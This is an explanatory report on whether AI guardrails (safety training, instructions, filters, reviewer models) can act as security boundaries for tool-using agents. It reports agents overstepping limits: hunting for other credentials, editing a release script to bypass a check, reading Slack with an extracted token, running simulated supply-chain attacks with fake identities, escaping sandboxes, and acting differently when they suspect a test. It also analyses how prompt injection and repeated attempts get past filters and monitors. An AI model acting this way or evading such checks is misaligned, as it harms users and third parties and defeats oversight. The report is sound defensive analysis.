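# Whether AI guardrails can serve as security boundaries

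## What guardrails and security boundaries are

AI guardrails are safeguards that make a language model less likely to do something harmful. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, instruct them on what to avoid, and add filters that check their inputs and outputs. A security boundary is an older idea from operating system design. It separates the more trusted parts of a system from the less trusted ones, and keeps them separate no matter what the less trusted parts do. For example, an operating system stops a program from opening a file it lacks permission to open.

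The difference between a guardrail and a security boundary matters most when a model can act. An agent is a model that works towards a goal by calling tools, reading the results and deciding on the next step. Agents read mail, edit code and run commands on real systems, so if a guardrail fails, an agent can leak a document or delete a database. Whether guardrails can serve as a boundary depends first on how an agent acts.

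### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a mailbox. Ordinary software around the model, the harness, does that on its behalf. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the arrangement as a contract: the developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, and the model chooses when to call them. The loop runs like this:

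1. The harness sends the model the user's request, together with a description of each tool.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments (for an email, the recipient and the text).
3. The harness runs the call.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model proposes another call or gives its final answer, and in the second case the loop ends.

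The model receives a tool's description and the result of each call, but not the code that runs the tool. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop of calls and results on its own servers, and the model may make several searches before the developer's software receives anything.

Two features of this loop cause most of the problems. First, the harness holds the credentials. A mail tool works because the harness has access to the user's account, so the mail server receives a valid request from that account whatever led the model to propose it. Second, tool results are added as text to the same conversation that holds the user's request. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes how each tool output joins the agent's context and influences its later actions.

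An email assistant might have tools to read a user's inbox, search their files and send mail. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the model proposes a call to read the inbox, and the harness returns the messages. In one of them, a stranger asks the assistant to find a confidential contract and forward it to an outside address. If the model treats that text as an instruction, it will propose a file search and then an email with the contract attached. Both calls are well formed and run with the user's own access, and the stranger has not broken into anything. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An outsider places text in something the model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction.

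### One word for two kinds of safeguard

The word "guardrail" has several meanings. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) defines guardrails as safety mechanisms that monitor and control model behaviour, and criticises existing ones for relying largely on ad hoc techniques and on validators that are themselves language models. Pozo Ramos's glossary entry, *guardrails*, uses the word for controls around a model, such as permission rules, approval prompts and sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict which files and networks a program can reach). This definition excludes anything built into the model, such as safety training. Hong and colleagues use the word broadly but distinguish "neural" guardrails, in which another model does the judging, from "symbolic" ones, which apply fixed checks.

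A single page of documentation can contain both kinds. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, written for developers who use the company's toolkit for building agents, includes a sample guardrail that uses a second model to check whether the user wants help with maths homework. Another sample rejects any tool call whose text contains a particular string of characters, as a sign that a secret is about to leak. But OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, in its advice for cybersecurity work, lists independent filesystem, network and identity boundaries as a separate item to enforce alongside the checks on tool calls.

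Part of the dispute over guardrails is about what the word means. Someone who says guardrails can't secure an agent may be thinking of the homework check, while someone who says they can may be thinking of the sandbox, and both may be right. From here on, this report uses "guardrail" in the narrow sense, which leaves a real question to argue about. In that sense, a guardrail is a safeguard that works by influencing or judging what a model does, such as safety training, instructions, filters and reviewing models. A permission check, a sandbox or a network block is an enforced control, which is a mechanism outside the model that applies a fixed rule.

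### What a boundary has to do

Microsoft publishes its criteria for deciding whether a reported weakness in Windows deserves a security update. They define a security boundary as a separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. A standard example is the separation between the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the ordinary programs that run on top of it. Each boundary on Microsoft's list prohibits specific actions. For example, one user cannot access or tamper with another user's data without authorisation. If someone finds a way to do so and the consequences are severe enough, Microsoft intends to fix the weakness.

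The same document has a separate category for defence-in-depth features, which make an attack harder but may have limitations "by design" that keep them from stopping it. Examples are User Account Control, which asks for an administrator's consent before a system-wide change, and the randomisation of memory addresses, which makes a program's layout hard to guess. By default, Microsoft does not issue security updates for bypasses of these features. Its reason is that a bypass poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker also needs a vulnerability in a security boundary or some other means, such as tricking a person.

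That reasoning holds only when a boundary stands behind the defence-in-depth feature, because the boundary makes losing the feature tolerable. If the email assistant's only defence is a filter for suspicious messages, getting past the filter is all an attacker has to do. A guardrail can therefore be a good defence-in-depth feature and still be unsuitable as the only defence.

Security boundaries can still be broken. Microsoft needs a policy on security updates because people keep finding holes in these boundaries. A mechanism can also resemble a security boundary without being one. Windows Server Containers, for example, isolate programs from one another but share a kernel, and Microsoft warns against relying on them to separate customers who may be hostile to each other.

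What must a mechanism be like to support a flat prohibition? The classic answer comes from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel behind the report worried less about intruders than about a legitimate user who could write any program he liked and turn it against the machine's own controls. Its proposal was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. One can picture the list as a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

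- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the checks, the checks are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the checks for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

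Anderson then judged a commercial system of the day, GCOS III on a Honeywell machine, by this standard. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call on the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and the supervisor ran mostly with that check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor itself could not serve as the reference monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Several teams had also already broken in, so the system failed the requirement to resist tampering.

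*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies Anderson's criteria to agents' tool calls, using a monitor that checks every call and involves no model in the decision. A language model acting as the monitor would struggle to meet the size requirement. If 300,000 instructions written by people were too many to analyse, the billions of learned numbers in a modern model are no easier, and Hong and colleagues argue that nobody can formally reason about the behaviour of a guardrail that depends on such a model. Testing is still possible, but Anderson's panel put little weight on it as proof. The panel argued that a team of hired attackers can reveal flaws, but that if the team finds none, the security of the system remains unknown.

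Guardrails and enforced controls both have trouble meeting the requirement that checks always run. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, calls this requirement complete mediation, meaning that the system must check that every access to every object is authorized. According to the documentation for OpenAI's toolkit, its guardrails on tool calls cover functions that developers define, but not the built-in tools that run shell commands, apply patches or operate a computer. Guardrails on the user's input also run alongside the agent by default, so a tool may have finished running before a guardrail flags the input.

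Fixed rules can leave the same gap. *Kairos* (2026) points out that if a monitor watches only an agent's declared tools, complete mediation becomes an assumption about the deployment. An agent that can write and run a script can act in ways that no list of tools covers. *Kairos* therefore puts the monitor at the edge of the agent's isolated environment, where the effects of scripts and tool calls must cross in the same form. Even a well-placed monitor must be able to interpret the actions it sees. *Tether* (2026) observes that earlier monitors for agents assume structured calls with explicit targets, an assumption that fails for agents that work through a command line.

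### The confused deputy

Even a flawless reference monitor would not stop the email assistant from sending out the contract. It would check whether the user may read the contract and send mail, and the user may do both.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes this kind of accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operating system let a compiler write to its own directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

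Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to specify which one it was using for which purpose. Adding rules did not help much. By his account, the conditions for opening a file eventually grew to fourteen "ands" and "ors", and each new clause either opened a security hole or broke a legitimate program. His solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The user gives the compiler a token for the output file, and the compiler writes there using only that token. A user who has no token for the billing file therefore cannot direct the compiler's output to it.

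The email assistant is also a confused deputy, because it acts with the user's authority on text a stranger wrote. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable". Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but he argues that prompt injection may never have a comparable fix because models do not firmly separate instructions from data. He says designers should concentrate on safeguards outside the model that limit what an attack can achieve, and suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

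The simplest such limit is least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. An assistant that summarises mail needs to read the inbox. It does not need to search files or send anything, and without those two tools the stranger's message can at worst spoil the summary. The restriction also limits what the assistant can do, so a user who wants it to answer mail as well has to restore the sending tool.

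### Two questions that sort the controls

Safeguards differ in whether they act inside or outside the model, and in whether they decide by a fixed rule or by judgement that a trained model has learned from examples.

| Control | Where it acts | How it decides | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Inside the model | Learned judgement | The model declines to forward the contract |
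| Instructions in the prompt | Inside the model | Learned judgement | "Never send confidential files to outsiders" |
| Filter built on a model | Outside | Learned judgement | Flags the stranger's message as suspicious |
| Second model that reviews actions | Outside | Learned judgement | Judges whether the user wanted this email sent |
| Text match | Outside | Fixed rule | Rejects emails that contain the word "confidential" |
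| Permission rule | Outside | Fixed rule | Refuses recipients outside the company |
| Sandbox or network block | Outside | Fixed rule | Stops the assistant's scripts from contacting outside servers |
| Withheld tool or credential | Outside | Fixed rule | Leaves the assistant without any means of sending mail |

No control in the table is both inside the model and fixed. Even a written instruction isn't fixed, because whether the model follows it depends on what the model learned in training. Anthropic says in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that instructions shape what the model tries to do, while the software around the model enforces the permission rules.

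People most often misclassify the reviewing model, which examines proposed commands before they run. *Tether* reports that many agent harnesses now use one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a reviewer in detail. A classifier, itself a Claude model, examines each action that simpler rules have not already allowed. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes the results of tool calls because they could contain hostile text. If the classifier rejects a call, the harness does not run it.

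This reviewer is outside the agent. It works from different input and has a veto, and removing the agent's prose from that input partly meets Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof. The veto is enforced mechanically, but a model decides when to use it by judging whether the user's words cover the action, and that judgement can be wrong. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a set of code changes as permission to overwrite their history.

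People also mistake fixed checks outside the model for good boundaries. The text match in the table is such a check, but a contract can leave in an email that never uses the word "confidential". Saltzer and Schroeder recommend listing what a program may do rather than what it may not. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people soon notice, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, perhaps for years. A boundary's coverage also matters. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to every command the agent runs in it and every process those commands start. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe the aim as limits that hold "even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing".

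### Three sources of failure

Anthropic's account of auto mode lists four reasons an agent can go wrong: prompt injection, honest mistakes, overeager behaviour, and a misaligned model that pursues its own goal. Anthropic wrote that it did not then see the last of these in practice. Overeager and misaligned agents both go beyond what the user authorised in pursuit of some end, so we can group them together. That leaves three sources of failure, and the email assistant can lose the contract through any of them.

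An outsider's text may steer the assistant, as in the stranger's message. The assistant may also make a mistake, such as picking the wrong Anna from the address book when the user asks it to send the contract to Anna. Or it may exceed its limits to complete a task. For example, if it is told to get the contract signed by five o'clock and the company's signing system is down, it may upload the document to an outside service that nobody approved.

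All three end with the same document reaching someone who should not have it, and Hong and colleagues note that either an attacker or an honest error can break a single constraint, such as a rule that larger refunds need approval. But the evidence that a safeguard works is different in each case. When Hong and colleagues replaced an older model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5 on a benchmark that includes an airline's service agent, the share of runs that violated a requirement fell from 52% to 20%. That is a large improvement for a company worried about mistakes, which happen without anyone looking for a weakness. An attacker, however, will deliberately look for ways to cause the violations that remain. This is why Saltzer and Schroeder did not count features that only prevent mistakes as protection.

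The overeager agent falls between the two. It has no hostile intent, but it tries again when something blocks it. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent met a login error and began to search for other credentials. In another, an agent failed a safety check before a software release and repeated the command with the check turned off. A safeguard that handles isolated mistakes well may do much worse against an agent that tries to get around refusals.

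A permission rule that blocks emails to every outside recipient would keep the contract out of all the emails in these examples, whatever prompted them. Blocking uploads as well would keep it from the signing service. But the email rule would also stop the user from sending the contract to an outside lawyer. Distinguishing that email from the one the stranger asked for requires knowing what the user wanted, and a fixed rule can account for that only if the user has specified it in advance.

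## Safety training and instructions inside the model

The main advantage of safeguards inside the model is that they can cover situations nobody wrote a rule for. For example, a rule that blocks every outside recipient would block both the user's lawyer and a stranger, but a language model can often tell them apart because it has the user's request. Developers build these safeguards by training the model on preferred answers, training it to prioritize some instructions over others, and adding instructions to its prompt. Each method makes a harmful action less likely, but the model can still propose one.

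### What training changes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it computes a score s for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The software that runs the model then picks the next token at random, in proportion to these probabilities. A tool call consists of tokens like any other output, so after reading the stranger's message, the email assistant has some probability of proposing a summary and some probability of proposing an email with the contract attached.

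An exponential is never zero, so the formula gives every token a nonzero chance of being chosen. The software often discards the least likely tokens before choosing one, which can make an action impossible after a given text. But the scores depend on the whole conversation, so the same action may be likely after a different text.

Training on preferred answers shifts these probabilities. People, or other models working from written guidelines, grade a model's answers, and the training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that answers with high grades become more common. A widely used version adds a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Its ideal result has an exact form:

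new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

Here r is the grade and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that before training the assistant forwarded the contract in 20% of cases and declined in 80%. If declining earns a grade higher by 10β, the odds of forwarding fall from 1 to 4 to about 1 to 88,000. But training only reweights the model's answers, so any answer that was possible before is still possible afterwards. The graders also saw only the situations that came up in training, so the model's response to a message unlike any of those depends on how well the training generalizes.

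Developers train for this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the flagship model it released in September, describes several methods. OpenAI has the model work through many examples of how its written principles apply in practice. It penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they arise in other training tasks. It also trains the model to resist attacks generated by an automated attacker, GPT-Red, while still completing legitimate work. To check whether this resistance extends to other attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts in one set of tests from an attacker not used in training.

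A model can refuse a task it is able to do, so a refusal doesn't show that it lacks the ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two products as the same model, with looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity in Mythos. The model behind Fable can therefore do whatever Mythos can do in those fields.

### Ranking instructions and writing prompts

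A model receives text from several parties. The application's developer supplies a system prompt with standing instructions, the user adds requests, and tool results can contain text from anywhere. The harness joins all of this into one sequence, with markers between the parts to show where each came from.

Developers train models to give these parts different authority. Instructions in the system prompt outrank the user's, which outrank those in a web page or an email. OpenAI calls this order an instruction hierarchy and tests it against two kinds of attack. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect attack, a third party tries to redirect the agent with text such as the stranger's message.

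A system prompt is much easier to change than a model, since a developer only has to write it. OpenAI measured the effect of one such text, a confirmation policy with instructions on when to stop and ask for the user's approval. It placed its models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, and gave them ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. Every task could be completed safely. The models received the policy in some runs but not others. The table shows the share of runs with each bad outcome for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

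| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

A page of policy instructions cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by a factor of five. Better training helped more, since Astra did better overall without the policy than Sol did with it. The benefits of the two safeguards do not simply add up. The policy helped Astra much less than it helped Sol, and it did not reduce data leaks, the failure that matters for the contract. OpenAI made these tests hard on purpose, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but the results show that a model can break a rule that its instructions state plainly.

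### The argument from next-token prediction

David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published on 8 December 2025, makes the best-known argument that no amount of training could turn the ranking of instructions into a real boundary. The post starts with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is almost 30 years old. SQL is the language applications use to send commands to a database. A carelessly written web application builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. If the visitor typed a piece of SQL, the database may run it, letting the visitor read or change everything stored there.

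Engineers solved this with the parameterised query. The application sends the database a command with blanks and passes the visitor's text separately as values for the blanks. The database engine treats these values as data whatever they contain, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the input.

A language model has no equivalent of the blank. In David C's example, a recruitment system uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden an instruction in his CV to approve him. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's as the same kind of input, and it processes both the same way, by predicting the next token from all the text so far. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable" deputy.

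David C notes that Microsoft found marking outside text as data makes injection harder, and that even putting the text between XML tags (labels that open and close a passage) can help. In the email assistant, the harness would put tags around the stranger's message, and the system prompt would explain that anything between them is material to summarise. But the tags are themselves text, and their effect depends on what the model has learned. In his view, marking data and training models to put instructions first both add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not make.

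Next-token prediction does not imply that a model will be confused often, or even at all. A model that accurately predicts how a careful assistant would continue the conversation will ignore the stranger's request, but nothing in next-token prediction guarantees this. The database engine's design determines how it behaves, whereas the model's behaviour has to be measured for each model and each kind of attack. David C himself concludes that the best we can hope for is to reduce the likelihood of attacks or their impact. The argument does not establish how far the likelihood can fall.

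### How far the likelihood has fallen

OpenAI's own figures show a large improvement in resistance to prompt injection. In its automated tests of indirect injection, Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks and Astra 99.79%, so the failure rate dropped from almost 4% to about 0.2%. In the tests of direct attacks on the instruction hierarchy, Astra resisted 99.99%.

Those are averages per attack. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a harder test and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts on a scenario would succeed. It used 1,810 attacks selected from competitions held earlier in 2026, on agents that wrote code, called tools or operated a computer. The estimate was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, again a threefold improvement, but a company choosing an agent may accept 0.2% and not 8.5%. The attacks also predate Astra's release, so the test doesn't measure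 how the model would fare against someone who had studied it.

Anthropic's figures changed even faster. VentureBeat reports, citing the system card Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, that a single attack attempt in one setting succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a 19-scenario benchmark run by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A single attempt against Mythos Preview succeeded 0.1% of the time, and the rate remained near zero after 100 attempts. The corresponding single-attempt rate for the older Claude Opus 4.6 was about 18%.

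The drop from 18% to 0.1% between models from the same company is large and happened in a short time, which suggests that models need not remain easy to fool. This doesn't contradict David C's argument, since he said developers could hope to lower the likelihood of a model being fooled. The nineteen scenarios also cover only a small part of what an agent may read.

Such figures soon go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after the one for Astra. A customer who relies on a measured rate therefore has to ask for a new one whenever the model changes.

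### What repetition does to a small failure rate

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model's failure rate is 1%, the probability that it withstands 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The chance of getting through passes 50% at the 69th attempt. The next table shows the same calculation for the two failure rates OpenAI reports for Astra.

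| Failure rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.21% (Astra, indirect attacks) | 3% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.01% (Astra, direct attacks) | 0.15% | 1% | 10% |

If the failure rate falls tenfold, an attacker needs roughly ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of success. This is useful, but whether it is enough depends on how many attempts the attacker can make, and sending an email costs almost nothing.

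Real attempts are not independent, however, and Anthropic's February figures show that the formula can be far off. With a 17.8% success rate per attempt, independent attempts would reach a 78.6% chance of at least one success after about eight tries. In Anthropic's test, reaching 78.6% took 200 attempts. This is probably because the scenarios differ. In some, an attack succeeds almost at once, while in others every attack in the test fails and further attempts achieve nothing.

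When failures cluster, a typical target is safer than the formula suggests, but a target with the weakness is in much greater danger. Suppose 100 companies run email assistants, and a certain attack always works on one of them and never on the other 99, so the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks a company at random and tries 100 times has a 1% chance of success, far below the 63% that the formula gives. But an attacker who tries each company once is certain to get in.

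The formula assumes that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, but an attacker who sees what failed will learn from it and change the next attempt. OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (attempts by a user to talk a model out of its refusals) allow for this. In one of them, automated attackers adjust to the model's answers, and the model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Because many companies build on the same few models, a message that works against one assistant may also work against others with a similar set-up.

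David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack over repeated attempts, so he advises developers to log failed tool calls to spot an attack early. The logs won't show these attempts if the attacker practises on his own subscription to the same product instead of on the victim's system.

Because of these effects, nobody can compute the risk to a particular deployment from a published rate per attempt. The true risk could be far lower than the formula predicts because of clustering, or far higher because a persistent attacker learns. The second possibility matters more for a security boundary, which is meant to stop such attackers.

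Repetition matters even without an attacker, because agents perform many tasks. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had a monitoring model flag serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 such flags, or 0.063% of tasks, against 73 for Sol. At Astra's rate, a company that gave the agent 10,000 similar tasks a day could expect about six such actions daily. In one case, Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages, when the user had asked only for help with duplicate notifications. In another, a safeguard blocked software releases from unreviewed code, and Astra edited the release script to allow an exception.

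### Restraint as a measured rate

In those two cases, the agent went past a limit to finish its task, without any outsider misleading it. The previous section described this overeager behaviour. Training against it produces what we might call restraint, but this too holds only some of the time.

Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, checked whether the model would attack targets outside a cybersecurity exercise. The Institute set up difficult simulated exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other models simulated the outside world, so no real system was at risk. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would normally block such activity, were off.

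Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others depend on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. During its runs, Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

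Clearer instructions reduced the rate of this behaviour about thirtyfold in an earlier round of the test, which OpenAI describes in the Astra card. The model showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. But if runs are independent, a 0.4% rate still gives a one in three chance of at least one attack in 100 runs, and the simulated victims here would be people who had no say in the instructions.

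The Institute warns that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. If the model attacked only when it correctly judged the targets to be fake, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But OpenAI's account reports earlier security incidents in which models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then went beyond what they were allowed to do, which is a reason not to rely on that interpretation.

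Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Better training can only partly address this problem, because a model has only the words in front of it and can't look up who someone is and what that person may do, as a permission system can. In an August 2026 report on prompt logs left behind by attackers, the security research group Cisco Talos found that an unverified claim to own the target equipment was in many cases enough to get a model's help.

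OpenAI's own tests mostly suggest that Astra has more restraint than Sol, although the simulation could be read as showing the opposite. In one test, the company took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a shortcut in the surrounding test equipment, which the model had no authority to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the equipment in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In another, the model met a warning or an access error during office work. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

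So the same model scored zero in one test of staying within scope and 29.2% in another. Part of the gap between Astra and Sol in the Institute's test may come from skill, since the figure counts completed attacks and a weaker model may try and fail. Even so, the contrast between the two tests shows that a zero score establishes little. If OpenAI had seen no attacks in 500 runs, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (at 95% confidence), and that limit would apply only to situations like those in the test. OpenAI likewise says that its planted shortcut provides limited evidence about other tasks.

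Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But suspicions of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test.

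Companies have begun to base release decisions on measurements of a model's restraint. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to release in October. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. The decision treats restraint as a matter of degree, and the company judges for itself how much a model needs before release.

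OpenAI still relies mainly on the model itself. In the Astra card, it calls the model's underlying alignment the main way to avoid harm from misaligned behaviour and adds, "There is no substitute for this." David C, by contrast, wants designers to concentrate on fixed safeguards outside the model. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI is discussing a model that misbehaves of its own accord, across millions of tasks too varied for any list of rules to cover, while David C is concerned with an outsider searching for the one text that works. OpenAI also describes trained refusals as only one layer of its defences against cyber abuse, alongside classifiers and later detection. Bloomberg reports that the company paused training of its most capable models after a series of security incidents and resumed in the autumn only after cutting off the models' access to the internet.

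## Filters and models that review inputs and actions

With safety training alone, the model an attacker is trying to fool also decides whether to comply. A filter adds a second check, but most filters are trained models too, so they also make mistakes. Their value depends on how often they are wrong and how easily an attacker can find the cases they get wrong.

### Three places to check

An input filter reads the user's request, or the result of an agent's tool call, before the model does. A common design is a small language model trained on ordinary text mixed with known attacks. It scores how much the text looks like an attack, and if the score is above a threshold, the harness withholds the text or refuses the request. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic runs a probe over each tool result. If the result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the harness still passes it on but adds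 a warning to treat it with suspicion.

In the email example, the input filter scans the stranger's message when the harness fetches the inbox. A message that tells the assistant to ignore its user would probably score high, but a polite request for a copy of the contract looks like any other business email, and the filter can't detect that the sender has no right to the contract.

An output filter checks the model's answer, sometimes while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Anthropic that checks each batch of tokens as it appears, together with the request that led to it. Such a filter does little to protect the email assistant, because the user may receive a good summary while the assistant sends the contract out in a tool call. The filter misses this unless the developer has it check tool calls too.

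A reviewer like the one in auto mode checks each tool call before the harness runs it. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to do this. The model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions, everything the agent has done so far and the proposed call. It labels the call safe or unsafe and names the type of risk. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) combines fixed rules with an optional judging model and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. A call marked "review" waits for a person or a further check. AgentTrust also returns "review" when it can't reach the judging model, so an outage doesn't let calls through unchecked.

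In the email assistant example, the reviewer sees a request to summarise the morning's messages, then a call that sends a contract to an address the user never mentioned. Even if the stranger's message sounded innocent, the call doesn't fit the request, so this is the best of the three places to catch the attack. The attack would be harder to catch if the user had told the assistant to deal with whatever had come in.

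When auto mode's reviewer blocks a call, the harness sends the refusal and the reason back to the agent and tells it to find a safer way rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and prompts the user. If an unattended run on Anthropic's cloud reaches either limit, it waits until someone opens the session and answers, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Before reaching a limit, an overeager agent can keep trying, and each attempt adds to the chance that one will get past the reviewer, just as repeated attempts do against the model.

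### Missed detections and false alarms

A filter's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. If a filter scores actions, lowering the threshold for blocking catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. Filters that assign labels involve the same tradeoff. For example, Qwen3Guard can label a command "controversial" as well as "unsafe". In the comparison of reviewers in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), it runs in a strict mode in which either label blocks the command.

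Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when an agent is busy. If the agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day, a reviewer with a 0.5% false alarm rate wrongly stops 50 of them. If ten of the calls are dangerous and the reviewer catches nine, only about one in seven of its 59 stops is justified. A person who has to check every stop will soon expect the next one to be a false alarm.

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in its original account of the feature. Auto mode's reviewer works in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second stage reviews only the calls flagged by the first, and reasons step by step before deciding.

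| Test set | Sample | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions from real sessions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On its own, the first stage would have wrongly stopped about 850 of the 10,000 calls. The second stage cut that to about 40. But the second stage can only clear calls that the first one flagged, so it can't catch what the first missed, and it adds a miss whenever it clears a dangerous call. The 17% miss rate also comes from a small sample, about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

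The choice of test cases matters at least as much as the sample size. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of 142 actions that went beyond the user's authorisation and blocked 20% of 111 that stayed within it. Some of the misses occurred because auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without sending them to the reviewer. But the miss rate was still 70% for the kinds of unauthorised action that do go to the reviewer. This is a second-hand account of a test that deliberately varied how much damage a task could do, so 81% is a poor estimate for ordinary work. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's 17% would hold on someone else's tasks.

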